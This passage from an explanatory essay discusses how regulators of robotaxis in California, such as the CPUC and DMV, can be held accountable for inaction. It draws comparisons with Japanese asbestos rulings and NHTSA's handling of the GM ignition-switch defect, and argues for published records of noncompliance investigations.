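The authorities that grant permits also choose what to look for. In August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock, seven months after San Francisco had warned the agency about stalled robotaxis. Within days, Cruise vehicles were blocking emergency responders. The DMV, a separate agency, did not adopt a rule requiring reports of immobilised vehicles until April 2026, more than three years after the city's warning.

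People harmed by a regulator's inaction can rarely win damages in the United States. California law generally protects public bodies from claims over failed inspections and discretionary decisions about permits, and federal law similarly protects the government from claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. Courts in Japan have been more willing to hold the state liable. In 2014 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state had to compensate asbestos workers in Osaka because it had unlawfully delayed using its power to require ventilation in factories.

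There are good reasons to keep regulators' liability narrow. Taxpayers would pay the damages, and officials might refuse every new permit to protect themselves. They might also avoid collecting data, because a regulator that receives a warning and ignores it is easier to sue than one that never received it.

It is fair to judge a regulator, like a remote assistant, by what it knew and what it could have done. In 2014, General Motors recalled millions of cars because faulty ignition switches could cut power to the airbags. NHTSA had held a police crash report linking the switches to airbag failure since 2007. In 2015, the US transportation department's inspector general criticised how the agency collected and analysed safety data. NHTSA had less excuse for missing this defect than a regulator would have for missing an error that left no trace in any record it could obtain.

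Elected officials can demand explanations even when courts cannot award damages. The California legislature held a hearing on the DMV's new rules in June 2026. The following month, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state to make companies share live operational data with city officials, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. He was responding partly to the Fourth of July fireworks, when crews reportedly took three to four hours to remove some stalled vehicles. If the city received that data, its own officials would have to explain any failure to act on it.

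A legislature can judge a regulator's work only if the regulator records it. For notices of noncompliance, this means publishing how many the DMV received, how many it investigated, how long the investigations took and what it required the company to change. If ten officers report the same error at the same junction and the DMV does nothing, it should have to explain why, even if nobody can sue it.
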